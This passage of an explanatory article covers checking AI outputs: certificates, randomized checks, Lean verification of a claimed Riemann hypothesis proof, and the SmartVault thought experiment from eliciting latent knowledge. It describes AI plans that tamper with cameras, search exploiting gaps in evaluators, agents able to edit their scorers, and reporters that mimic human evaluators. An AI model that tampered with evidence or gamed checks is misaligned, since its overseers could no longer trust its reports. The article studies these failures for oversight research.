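# Checking AI outputs in formal domains and in domains known only through sensors

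## What is output checking, and what would it replace?

Output-based oversight means judging an AI system by checking what it produces or brings about, without relying on its reasoning or its own reports. The overseer is the person or process that decides whether to accept the work. The idea comes from AI safety research and is meant to help people decide what to accept as they give more and more work to systems whose methods they cannot follow.

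How well output checking works depends heavily on the task. Suppose a system far more capable than its overseer has to find the prime factors of a very large number and also keep a diamond safe in a vault.

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number that is the product of two large primes. Cook's *New RSA number factored* rates an RSA encryption key of that size as about as hard to break as a 74-bit secret key, which has some 19 billion trillion possible values. Anyone can confirm the result without knowing how Lu found the factors. The entry *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) on PrimePages, an online catalogue of prime numbers, gives every digit of the larger factor. A reader can divide RSA-260 by it using school arithmetic, see that nothing remains, and run a standard test that both factors are prime. Multiplying the two factors back together by hand would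 take 16,900 single-digit products, or about a weekend of work.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that runs the defences of a vault holding a diamond, while the owner watches through a camera. The system's plans are too complicated for the owner to follow, so the owner judges them by the camera's picture. A plan that protects the diamond gives a good picture, but so does a plan that swaps it for a fake or interferes with the camera, and the owner can't use arithmetic to check which has happened. The diamond's safety is a sensor-mediated outcome, meaning a state of the world that the overseer learns of only through instruments, records or witnesses.

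For either job, the overseer needs a specification, a precise statement of the goal, and a checker, a procedure that accepts or rejects what the system submits. For RSA-260, the specification is "two primes whose product is this number", and the checker multiplies the submitted numbers and tests whether each is prime. For the vault, the specification might be "the diamond is on its pedestal", and the checker is a person looking at a screen.

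### Generating an answer and checking it

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding one, about the same amount, or much more. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of each. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

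NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The common intuition that checking is easier than solving comes largely from these problems, but they are weak evidence for a general rule, because a problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops. An overseer can get around this by rejecting any program that does not obviously stop, or by requiring an argument that it does. The system that produces the work then also has to make it checkable, and formal proof is the most developed form of this arrangement.

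People can also make checking easier by preparing for it. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of test cases for a coding problem. Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is more verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, checks are fast and can run in bulk, scores track quality closely, and solutions can be ranked. If the law holds, AI should become strongest at the tasks that are easiest to check.

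However, a checker that is useful for training may still be too unreliable to trust. A camera feed is fast, and everyone can agree on what it shows. Scores based on it may closely track the diamond's safety across thousands of ordinary plans, yet be high for an unsafe plan that a powerful search picked because it looked so good on camera.

### What overseers would otherwise need to know

Latent knowledge is information that a model uses but that does not appear in its outputs. In the vault story, the system chooses among plans using a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show. To forecast the picture correctly after someone has interfered with the camera, the predictor must somehow represent the interference. It therefore already contains the fact the owner most needs. If the owner could ask about it and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding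 how the interference works.

Christiano and colleagues called the problem of getting that answer "eliciting latent knowledge," or ELK. People can train a model only on questions whose answers they know, so the model may learn to say whatever a person would believe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

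Overseers can also judge the process behind the work. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* illustrates the difference with a string theory textbook. A reader can judge the output by trying to follow the book's claims, or judge the process by looking at the reputation of the professors behind it and the peer review. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research lab that built AI tools for reasoning, gives the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trust in process. Engineers had no earlier launch of the same telescope to learn from, but they expected it to work because its modules and deployment plan were well understood.

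Most real judgements mix the two, as an example from Carlsmith shows. A detective hears Bob's alibi and finds it detailed and consistent, which counts in Bob's favour partly because he probably could not invent such a good story. A superintelligent Bob could, so the same story would be much weaker evidence. By contrast, an overseer can check proposed factors of RSA-260 by multiplying them, and the result is the same whether an honest student or a hostile superintelligence supplied them. When a check does not depend on who supplied the answer, the overseer can accept an answer that passes without solving ELK, reading the system's reasoning or forming a view of its motives.

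A reliable check lets people accept a piece of work without access to the system's latent knowledge, but they may still need that knowledge for other purposes. For example, confirming that a pair of factors is correct doesn't show whether the system has found a method that would also break much longer keys, which its owners might badly want to know.

### Search with an automated evaluator

Engineers and mathematicians already work this way with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and selection. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write in *AlphaEvolve* that the human defines "What?" and the system figures out "How?". The user writes an evaluator, a function that takes a candidate solution and returns one or more scores. If the aim is to find the largest graph (a network of points and links) with some property, the evaluator runs the candidate program,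 checks that the graph it builds has the property, and returns the graph's size. Language models rewrite the more promising programs, the evaluator scores the rewrites, and the scores guide the next round.

The models do offer reasons. In one sample output, a paragraph on why a larger network should learn more complex features comes before the proposed change to the code. The evaluator takes no account of it. A bad argument attached to a good program does no harm, and a persuasive argument attached to a bad program does no good. Novikov and colleagues credit this arrangement with keeping the language models' incorrect suggestions out of the results. (Users can add a language model's grades for qualities such as simplicity, and that part of the score has no such protection.)

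The method has found things people had missed. AlphaEvolve discovered a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting on a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quoted the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of Google's AI chips. Selection by score will tend to produce such designs, since a candidate does not have to make sense to anyone to be kept.

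In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and knowingly accepted the same trade-off. In their usual mode, the system evolves programs that search for a mathematical object. These programs are often hard to interpret, but the object they produce is well defined and anyone can examine it. Newer systems work the same way. The standing instructions given to the model in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) say that it improves a program "against a formal evaluator" and that only one file counts towards the score.

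All this stops where a program can no longer do the marking. Novikov and colleagues put tasks that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

### How a check can mislead

Checking an output means writing a specification of what people want, gathering evidence about whether the output meets it, and reaching a verdict. Each of these steps can go wrong.

An honest error is a wrong verdict that nobody was trying to bring about, as when a referee misses a gap in a long argument. Such errors need not be rare or random. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that research on making AI safe contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They assume that the AIs doing this research are not scheming, meaning that none of them covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.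 They argue that the work would still contain systematic errors that nobody detects, and that these could add up to a convincing but badly wrong assessment of whether a new system is safe. They present this as something that could happen, not as a measured rate.

A checker can correctly report that an output meets its specification even when the specification is wrong. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this and called it a "cheating phenomenon". For example, a problem might require some quantity to be positive everywhere, while the program tests only a finite set of points. The system found candidates that exploited gaps of this kind. They passed at the tested points, but that did not show they had the property the mathematicians wanted.

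Writing a good specification can be most of the work. Georgiev and colleagues needed a few hours at most, on average, for the initial setup of a problem. Finding what the first specification left out can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, reports that the experts spent many months uncovering the hidden constraints that steered the system towards valid solutions.

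Tampering means making the evidence look good without bringing about the outcome it is supposed to show. The standard example is a doctored camera. Ought argues that people cannot write down everything they care about over the long term, so they rely on measures that do not fully separate "things seem good" from "things are good". If compromising a sensor is the easier way to get a high score, enough optimisation will eventually find it. This does not require malice, because a search that keeps whatever scores best will keep a tampering plan if it comes across one.

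Program search carries a similar risk, because a coding agent that could edit its evaluator could give itself any score. Designers respond by putting the evaluator out of the agent's reach. *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026), which searches for programs that calculate how particles scatter, lets the agent write freely in one environment and scores the result in another that the agent cannot change. By default, *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) also bars the competing systems from reading the evaluator's source code. This separation is harder to arrange in a vault, where the system has to act in the same room as the camera.

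These failures are worth distinguishing mainly because they need different remedies. A second careful reader helps catch honest errors but can't fix a specification that describes the wrong goal. Methods that catch accidents may also fail against deceit. Carlsmith notes that a code review may catch an employee's innocent bugs but miss the ones the employee is hiding. How a failure is classified depends partly on how people wrote the specification. If the vault's specification says "the camera shows a diamond", a doctored feed satisfies it, so the specification is at fault. The same feed counts as tampering if the specification says "the diamond is on its pedestal".

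### Where outputs are enough

Where can people accept an AI system's work by checking its output alone, and where would they still need to learn what the system knows? Factoring is clearly a case of the first kind, and the vault is a case of the second. Software, the laboratory sciences and AI research are harder to classify, and the answer may vary within each field.

Even one project in pure mathematics can need several kinds of check. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Kakeya sets in spaces with finitely many points. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. The evaluator scored each construction on many large prime numbers, which checked it only for those primes. In three dimensions, a second AI system, AlphaProof, turned a general argument into a proof that software could check line by line. In four dimensions, the argument involved elliptic curves and AlphaProof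 could not handle it at the time, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, draws the boundary separately for each claim. Passing tests or a proof checker supports the claim that a program or proof meets the stated constraints, but it does not automatically support a broad empirical claim or an explanation of how something works. Checks on everyday products are limited in a similar way. A layperson clicking around a site like Instagram can see whether the photographs load, but not whether the site leaks its users' passwords. Wei counts such a site as easy to check because any layperson can quickly see whether it works, but working properly also includes keeping passwords secure.

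## Why can a proof from an untrusted system be trusted?

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a known small probability, no matter who submits the claim. A checker is complete if every true claim has a proof that it will accept.

A checker can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything, but neither checker would be useful. An overseer who distrusts the submitter should care more about soundness, because if the checker accepts even a few false claims, a capable system may find them. When the checker wrongly rejects a good proof, the overseer loses a result, but the submitter can often try again with the proof in another form.

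### Certificates

A certificate is an object that comes with a claim and lets a checker confirm it quickly. Suppose someone claims that 8051 is not a prime number. A person testing this alone might divide by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, and would find a divisor on the 23rd attempt. A person who also receives the certificate, 83, needs only one division to confirm that 8051 = 83 × 97. Nobody could supply such a certificate for a prime, because a prime has no divisor other than 1 and itself.

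Certificates also define NP precisely. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" case has a reasonably short certificate that a checker can test quickly, and the checker rejects every certificate offered for a "no" case. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For example, "Does 8051 have a divisor between 2 and 90?" is a question of this type, and 83 is the certificate for "yes".

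The definition requires short certificates only for "yes" answers, but factoring also has them for "no" answers. For example, the factorisation 8051 = 83 × 97 shows that 8051 has no divisor between 2 and 80, because 83 and 97 are both prime and so the only divisors are 1, 83, 97 and 8051. For many other problems in NP, such as whether a large sudoku-style grid has a solution, computer scientists know of no short certificate for "no".

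The gap in difficulty between finding factors and checking them widens as numbers grow. On 19 September 2026, 16 days after Lu factored RSA-260, Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic factored RSA-896, a challenge number with 896 binary digits, or 270 decimal ones. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to adapt existing open-source software to graphics processors, and ran the adapted software on idle machines. A laptop can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second. Anyone who does this need not worry about bugs in Claude's changes, because a bug could waste computing time but could not make two wrong numbers multiply to RSA-896.

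Weis also said that many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break 1024-bit keys, but that is a forecast about the resources needed, and checking the factors of RSA-896 does not verify it.

### Checking with random questions

A checker can test some claims cheaply by asking random questions. Suppose an untrusted system receives two matrices (square grids of numbers) A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns a matrix C that it says is their product. Multiplying A by B again using the school method takes n³ multiplications. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper check:

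1. Toss a coin for each of n positions to make a list r of zeros and ones, called a random vector.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and reject C if the two answers differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes n² multiplications, so a round takes about 3n². For matrices with 1,000 rows, that is about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion.

A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, then the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The check misses the error only if multiplying D by r gives zero in every row. In row i, the result is d times the j-th entry of r, plus terms that do not involve that entry. Whatever the other coin tosses give, changing the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes this total by d, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. Each round therefore misses the error with probability at most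 1/2. With fresh coins each time, 20 rounds all miss it with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the system returns a matrix C that has 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), multiplying r by B and then by A gives (41, 93), while multiplying r by C gives (41, 94), so the overseer rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), so the overseer misses the error.

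The prover, the party that submits the claim, must therefore not know r in advance. A prover who knew that r would be (1, 0) could write anything in the second column. Adding more rounds does not fix this. If the prover knows all 20 vectors and the matrices have more than 20 columns, some wrong C will pass every round, because 20 conditions are too few to determine each row. The overseer must toss the coins after the prover commits to an answer. The bound then holds for every wrong C, even one designed to be as hard to catch as possible, because the probability comes entirely from the overseer's coins.

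Interactive proofs extend this idea to a conversation. Suppose a prover claims that no relabelling of the points in one network of points and links turns it into another. Even with only 20 points, there are about 2.4 billion billion relabellings to check. Instead of trying them all, the overseer secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same network under different labels, the shuffled copy contains no clue, so the prover can only guess and has about a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row.

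Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that exchanges like this let a checker with a modest amount of computing time confirm the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomically long time. One example is working out which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

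### How a proof assistant checks a long proof

The natural certificate for a mathematical theorem is a proof. Journal proofs are awkward certificates because they omit steps that experts can fill in, and a referee may fill one in wrongly. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, only a computer can do this for a long proof.

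Lean is the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, who use it to write definitions, statements and proofs as code. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its shared library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines, and a new proof can cite any of these theorems.

In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that takes any proof of p and returns a proof of q. If `f` is such a function and `h` is a proof of p, then `f h` (`f` applied to `h`) is a proof of q. To check this step, the kernel looks up the type of input `f` needs, confirms that `h` has that type, and records that the result proves q. If `h` proves something other than p, the kernel rejects the step. A long proof consists of many such steps nested together, along with a few other kinds, such as replacing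 a term with its definition.

The software that finds the steps does not have to be reliable. Mathematicians use programs called tactics to search for them, and increasingly they use language models, but the kernel goes over whatever comes out. A reader who wants to rely on the theorem has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement of the theorem, and can ignore everything else that went into writing the proof. (Kernels can have bugs, and people can misstate theorems.)

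Checking a formal proof needs no judgement, so the proof can be far longer than a referee could read. Hales gives two examples. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, is about 500,000 lines long and took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines that AI had generated in 11 days. The AI was translating a proof that people already understood.

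### The Riemann hypothesis proof

Two months later, people had to decide whether to accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody understood. Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes the primes, and states that every zero of this function has real part exactly 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at the negative even numbers. If this is true, the count of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Thousands of published results had assumed the hypothesis.

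On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Maier (2026) recounts in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge posted a four-page note and no paper. The proof was a Lean archive of 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines of code, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. It is almost seven times as long as Mathlib, and Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that it is probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written. Alpöge's timeline for the work covers less than six weeks. He credited the decisive idea to Claude and wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

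Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began publishing the results of checks the same day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that every file compiled without errors. The archive's five main theorems, which include the hypothesis and a version for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A Lean author can leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry` or add the desired conclusion as an axiom, but checking which axioms a theorem depends on exposes both. The Mathlib files also matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had changed Mathlib's definitions.

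Several kernels then checked the proof. Lean's own kernel replayed all 175,187 files. The nanoda kernel, written independently in the programming language Rust, accepted the full proof in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads. The kernel lean4lean ran out of its default allowance of steps on five files, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, declined the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. These failures of completeness delayed the acceptance of a valid proof but gave no sign that a checker might accept an invalid one.

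Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, whose model also helped find the proof. Readers can check the proof themselves, and this overlap would be a serious weakness if they had to rely on the agent's report. Sutherland posted the exported proof, a 61.6-gigabyte file, with its digital fingerprint and the commands to check it. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the con-leche run in a few minutes. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the archive themselves and obtained the same export.

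On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, which the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, two bodies that support the software and the library, endorsed. In it, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. They applied four criteria from a post on the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, which had appeared eight days before the proof:

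- **The formal statement is correct.** The theorem uses Mathlib's own definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on a formal statement more than a year earlier, so it was not something that Alpöge or Claude could tailor to the proof.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people confirmed this.
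- **The code proves that statement.** The community wrote a separate file containing the hypothesis and importing only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared it with the theorem in the archive and found an exact match.
- **The proof is valid.** Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

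The proof about con-leche and con-ron shows that the checker itself is sound in the strict sense. It holds "relative to set theory", so it assumes the foundations most mathematicians already rely on.

Lean source code can run programs while it compiles, so malicious code could in principle interfere with the computer compiling it. To guard against this, the communities ran the checkers on the exported proof, which is data that cannot run programs. Maier adds that volunteers rebuilt the archive in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, and got an identical export.

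The communities listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, but Maier recorded that run as still unfinished on the morning of 22 November. This discrepancy does little to weaken confidence in the proof, since the same kernel had already accepted every file separately and four independently written kernels had accepted the proof. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero".

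TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) contrasts the one day verification took with the months or years of expert review that a paper on such a problem would normally need.

### What kind of knowledge is this?

Philosophers disagree about what people gain when they accept a theorem because a computer has checked it. The argument began with the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the proof to a check of 1,834 graphs, which took a computer more than a month. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, note that the theorem still has no proof a person could check without a computer.

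Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem had made mathematics partly an experimental science. He held that anyone who believes the theorem because of their program needs the extra premise that carefully written programs reliably output true claims. Pure reasoning cannot establish that premise, because it concerns how a piece of equipment behaves. Tymoczko accepted that people know the theorem, but held that they know it empirically, as they know the boiling point of a liquid. Traditional proofs, by contrast, give a priori knowledge, whose justification does not depend on experience.

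Tyler Burge rejected this in 1998, using a comparison with memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof remembers that she has already proved a lemma and carries on. Her belief in the lemma rests on the reasoning she remembers, not on an experiment on her brain, and she doesn't need studies of her memory's reliability before relying on it. Burge calls memory a rational resource, something people may trust by default when they reason. A thermometer is an empirical resource, because trusting its reading goes beyond reasoning. Burge classes Appel and Haken's computer with memory because it carried out their own reasoning for them, only faster and without tiring.

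That default trust can be lost. If Appel and Haken learned that their computer was faulty, they would no longer be justified in believing the result, and the same is true of the mathematician if she learned that her memory was failing. Tymoczko and Burge therefore disagree mainly about whether people need evidence that the computer is reliable before they can rely on it. Tymoczko thinks they do, while Burge thinks they need only lack a reason to doubt it.

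Duede and Davey side with Burge, but they say the argument does not extend to a neural network's own verdicts. Appel and Haken could say in principle what their program was doing at any moment, for example that it was at a certain stage in looking for a colouring of map 734. Duede and Davey call such a process mathematically transparent. Suppose instead that someone trains a neural network to recognise which graphs need only four colours, finds no mistakes in testing, and then runs it on the 1,834 graphs. If the network classifies them all as four-colourable, its record is a good reason to believe the theorem, but nobody can say what reasoning it has carried out. Burge makes the same point about a mathematical genius whose explanations no one can follow. A long record of being right can justify believing the genius, but on Duede and Davey's view it does not give the listener mathematical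 knowledge.

If an opaque model writes out a proof and a transparent program checks it the way a person would, people can know the theorem a priori through the checker. They don't need to understand how the model found the proof, and the proof can be too long for anyone to read. This case was largely hypothetical in 2024, but the Riemann hypothesis proof now fits it closely.

Burge's default trust lapses when there is a reason for doubt. If a proof comes from a very capable system that might be hostile, the possibility that the system tampered with the checking computer could be such a reason. The volunteers who checked Alpöge's archive acted as if it were, using sandboxes, inert data, and kernels by different programmers, and repeating the work on many machines. These measures provide evidence that the equipment worked, which is what Tymoczko thought people needed. Burge could reply that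 such evidence only removes a doubt, and that the theorem still rests on the proof.

Most people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis have not run a checker and rely on reports from those who have. Mathematicians have always depended on one another in this way. Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proof is special because anyone can, in principle, check it without trusting anyone else. That is still possible with the exported proof, though the person checking it needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and has to trust a program to read it.

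### When no proof arrives

An overseer can rely on a proof that a system supplies, but can conclude very little when the system fails to supply one. The system may simply not have found a proof. For example, mathematicians have searched for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 without success, but it may still be true. The system may also have found a proof and withheld it. A checker cannot detect this because it only examines what it receives, even if the system's designers allow it to output only proofs.

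There may also be no proof to find. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, can express ordinary arithmetic, and could be listed by a computer, then some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from it. For example, the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. A checker that works from those axioms therefore cannot confirm every mathematical truth, however well it is programmed.

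To show that a claim is false, a system has to prove the opposite, often most simply by finding a counterexample. According to TechSpot, Alpöge reported in the summer of 2026 that Anthropic's Fable model had found one to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebraic geometry. A counterexample is a certificate that the conjecture is false, which decades of failed attempts to prove it had not provided.

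### When nobody understands the proof

The Riemann hypothesis proof drew complaints almost at once, mostly from people who accepted that it was correct. Landymore (2026) called it "basically incomprehensible" in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had said that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages and that posting it would be inappropriate. He later admitted that the figure was a joke and that he had deliberately made the text longer. The real length was 60,000 pages, most of which he guessed was unnecessary. Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading figure in formal proof, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

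Proofs have traditionally served two purposes. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a set of principles that researchers drew up in June 2026, describes them as giving the highest degree of certainty and also "imparting understanding". De Toffoli and Duede argue that understanding is essential, and that people should be able to grasp and share a proof. They suggest that the large number of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to rethink what they want from a proof. Duede's earlier argument, made with Davey, is compatible with this view because people can know that a theorem is true without knowing why.

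How much the loss matters depends on why people want the proof. Someone who needs the hypothesis as a step in another argument can use it now. Maier mentions that volunteers have already combined it with existing work to formally prove Robin's inequality, a related statement about the divisors of whole numbers. But mathematicians also read proofs for methods they can use elsewhere, and a kernel's verdict contains none.

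People may later come to understand a correct proof that nobody understands now. Hales describes an AI-written formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning, and Alpöge expects his own argument to become much simpler. *After the heroes* also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants mathematicians to get less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proof to replace the first one.

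That work has begun. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the Lean code. The outline is short. Number theory supplies an upper bound on certain sums over the primes, and a zero of the zeta function to the right of the line in Riemann's hypothesis would violate that bound. The function's symmetry then rules out zeros to the left. Almost all the difficulty is in proving the bound. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

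## Why can good camera footage hide a bad outcome?

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano and colleagues, describes a building called the SmartVault. It contains many sensors and many actuators, which are devices such as locks and doors that a controller can move. The owner can't operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled robber, so they build an AI system to do it. The owner then has to accept work they don't understand, with only camera footage to judge it by.

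### How the system chooses a plan

The system has three parts:

1. A predictor takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next.
2. A rating model forecasts how good a person would judge that footage to be. It learns this from people's ratings of predicted videos.
3. A search runs many action sequences through the predictor and the rating model, then carries out the one with the highest rating.

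The predictor forecasts the camera footage for each plan, and the search picks the plan whose predicted footage gets the highest rating. What happens to the diamond affects the rating only if it changes the predicted footage. Two plans with the same predicted footage therefore get the same rating, even if one keeps the diamond safe and the other loses it.

A tampering plan can also score higher than every honest plan. Suppose the best honest plan stops the robber in 97 of 100 predicted futures, and the camera shows an empty pedestal in the other three. A second plan places a screen that shows a recording of the diamond in front of the camera, so the footage looks right in all 100 futures. The search selects the second plan, although the robber can now take the diamond every time.

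The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a robber who uses a screen like this. If the screen goes up between two frames of video, a person watching can't see it happen. In the center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the robber instead swaps the diamond between two frames for a fake built to reflect light in essentially the same way.

### Training a reporter

To forecast the footage after a swap, the predictor has to represent the swap, and in that sense it knows something the owner doesn't. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but one sign they look for is a feature of the predictor's calculation that reliably tracks a fact and thereby makes its forecasts more accurate.

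The predictor may not represent everything the owner cares about. Once a screen covers the camera, the diamond's location no longer affects the footage, so an efficient predictor might not compute it. But it still has to represent the screen, so the owner could avoid this plan by asking whether the camera shows what is really in the room.

Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. People would train it on situations they fully understand. For example, a weak AI might operate the vault and sometimes try to tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone watching could tell. People would label these cases, and training would adjust the reporter until its answers matched the labels. The researchers hope the reporter would then also answer correctly about tampering that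 people can't detect.

This hope is reasonable because the predictor has already inferred what is happening, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer a question. But a different way of answering can also match the labels.

### Two reporters that fit the same data

To make the problem precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities for how each variable depends on others. The person's network might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's might instead have a separate variable for what is at each point in space.

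A reporter called the direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and translates its position into the person's terms. Another, the human simulator, uses only the action sequence and the predicted footage. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude and gives that as its answer.

The two reporters would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" as follows:

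| What happens | What a person watching concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it off in view of the camera | It is gone | No | No |
| A robber raises a screen slowly, then takes it | It is gone | No | No |
| A robber swaps it for a fake between frames | It is safe | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the first three cases, and the reporters give the same answers on those. They therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so training on these labels doesn't favor the direct translator. If training produces the human simulator, its answers add no information beyond the footage, and the search can again get a high rating by tampering.

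People's labelling mistakes make things worse, because the human simulator can copy them and get a lower loss than the direct translator, which is penalised for its correct answers. The tolerable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. If 10,000 examples are enough, a rate well below one in 10,000 is low enough, but a billion examples would need a rate of about one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues think such low rates may be achievable, for example by penalising an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong, and by training another AI to point out how those people might be mistaken.

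In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluation simulator" for a model that reports the best guess of its evaluator, human or otherwise. They proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, every model that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. They also proved that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce one.

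Their example is a model trained on an engineer's labels to classify computer code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned either to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. The difference appears only when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

The theorem about perfect labels is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that the training method doesn't favour any one of the models that perform equally well, and shows only that such a method may produce the simulator. Real training methods do favour some models over others, and the theorem would not apply to one that favoured honest answers. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the people and the model describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the problem of translating between their descriptions.

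### What current models do

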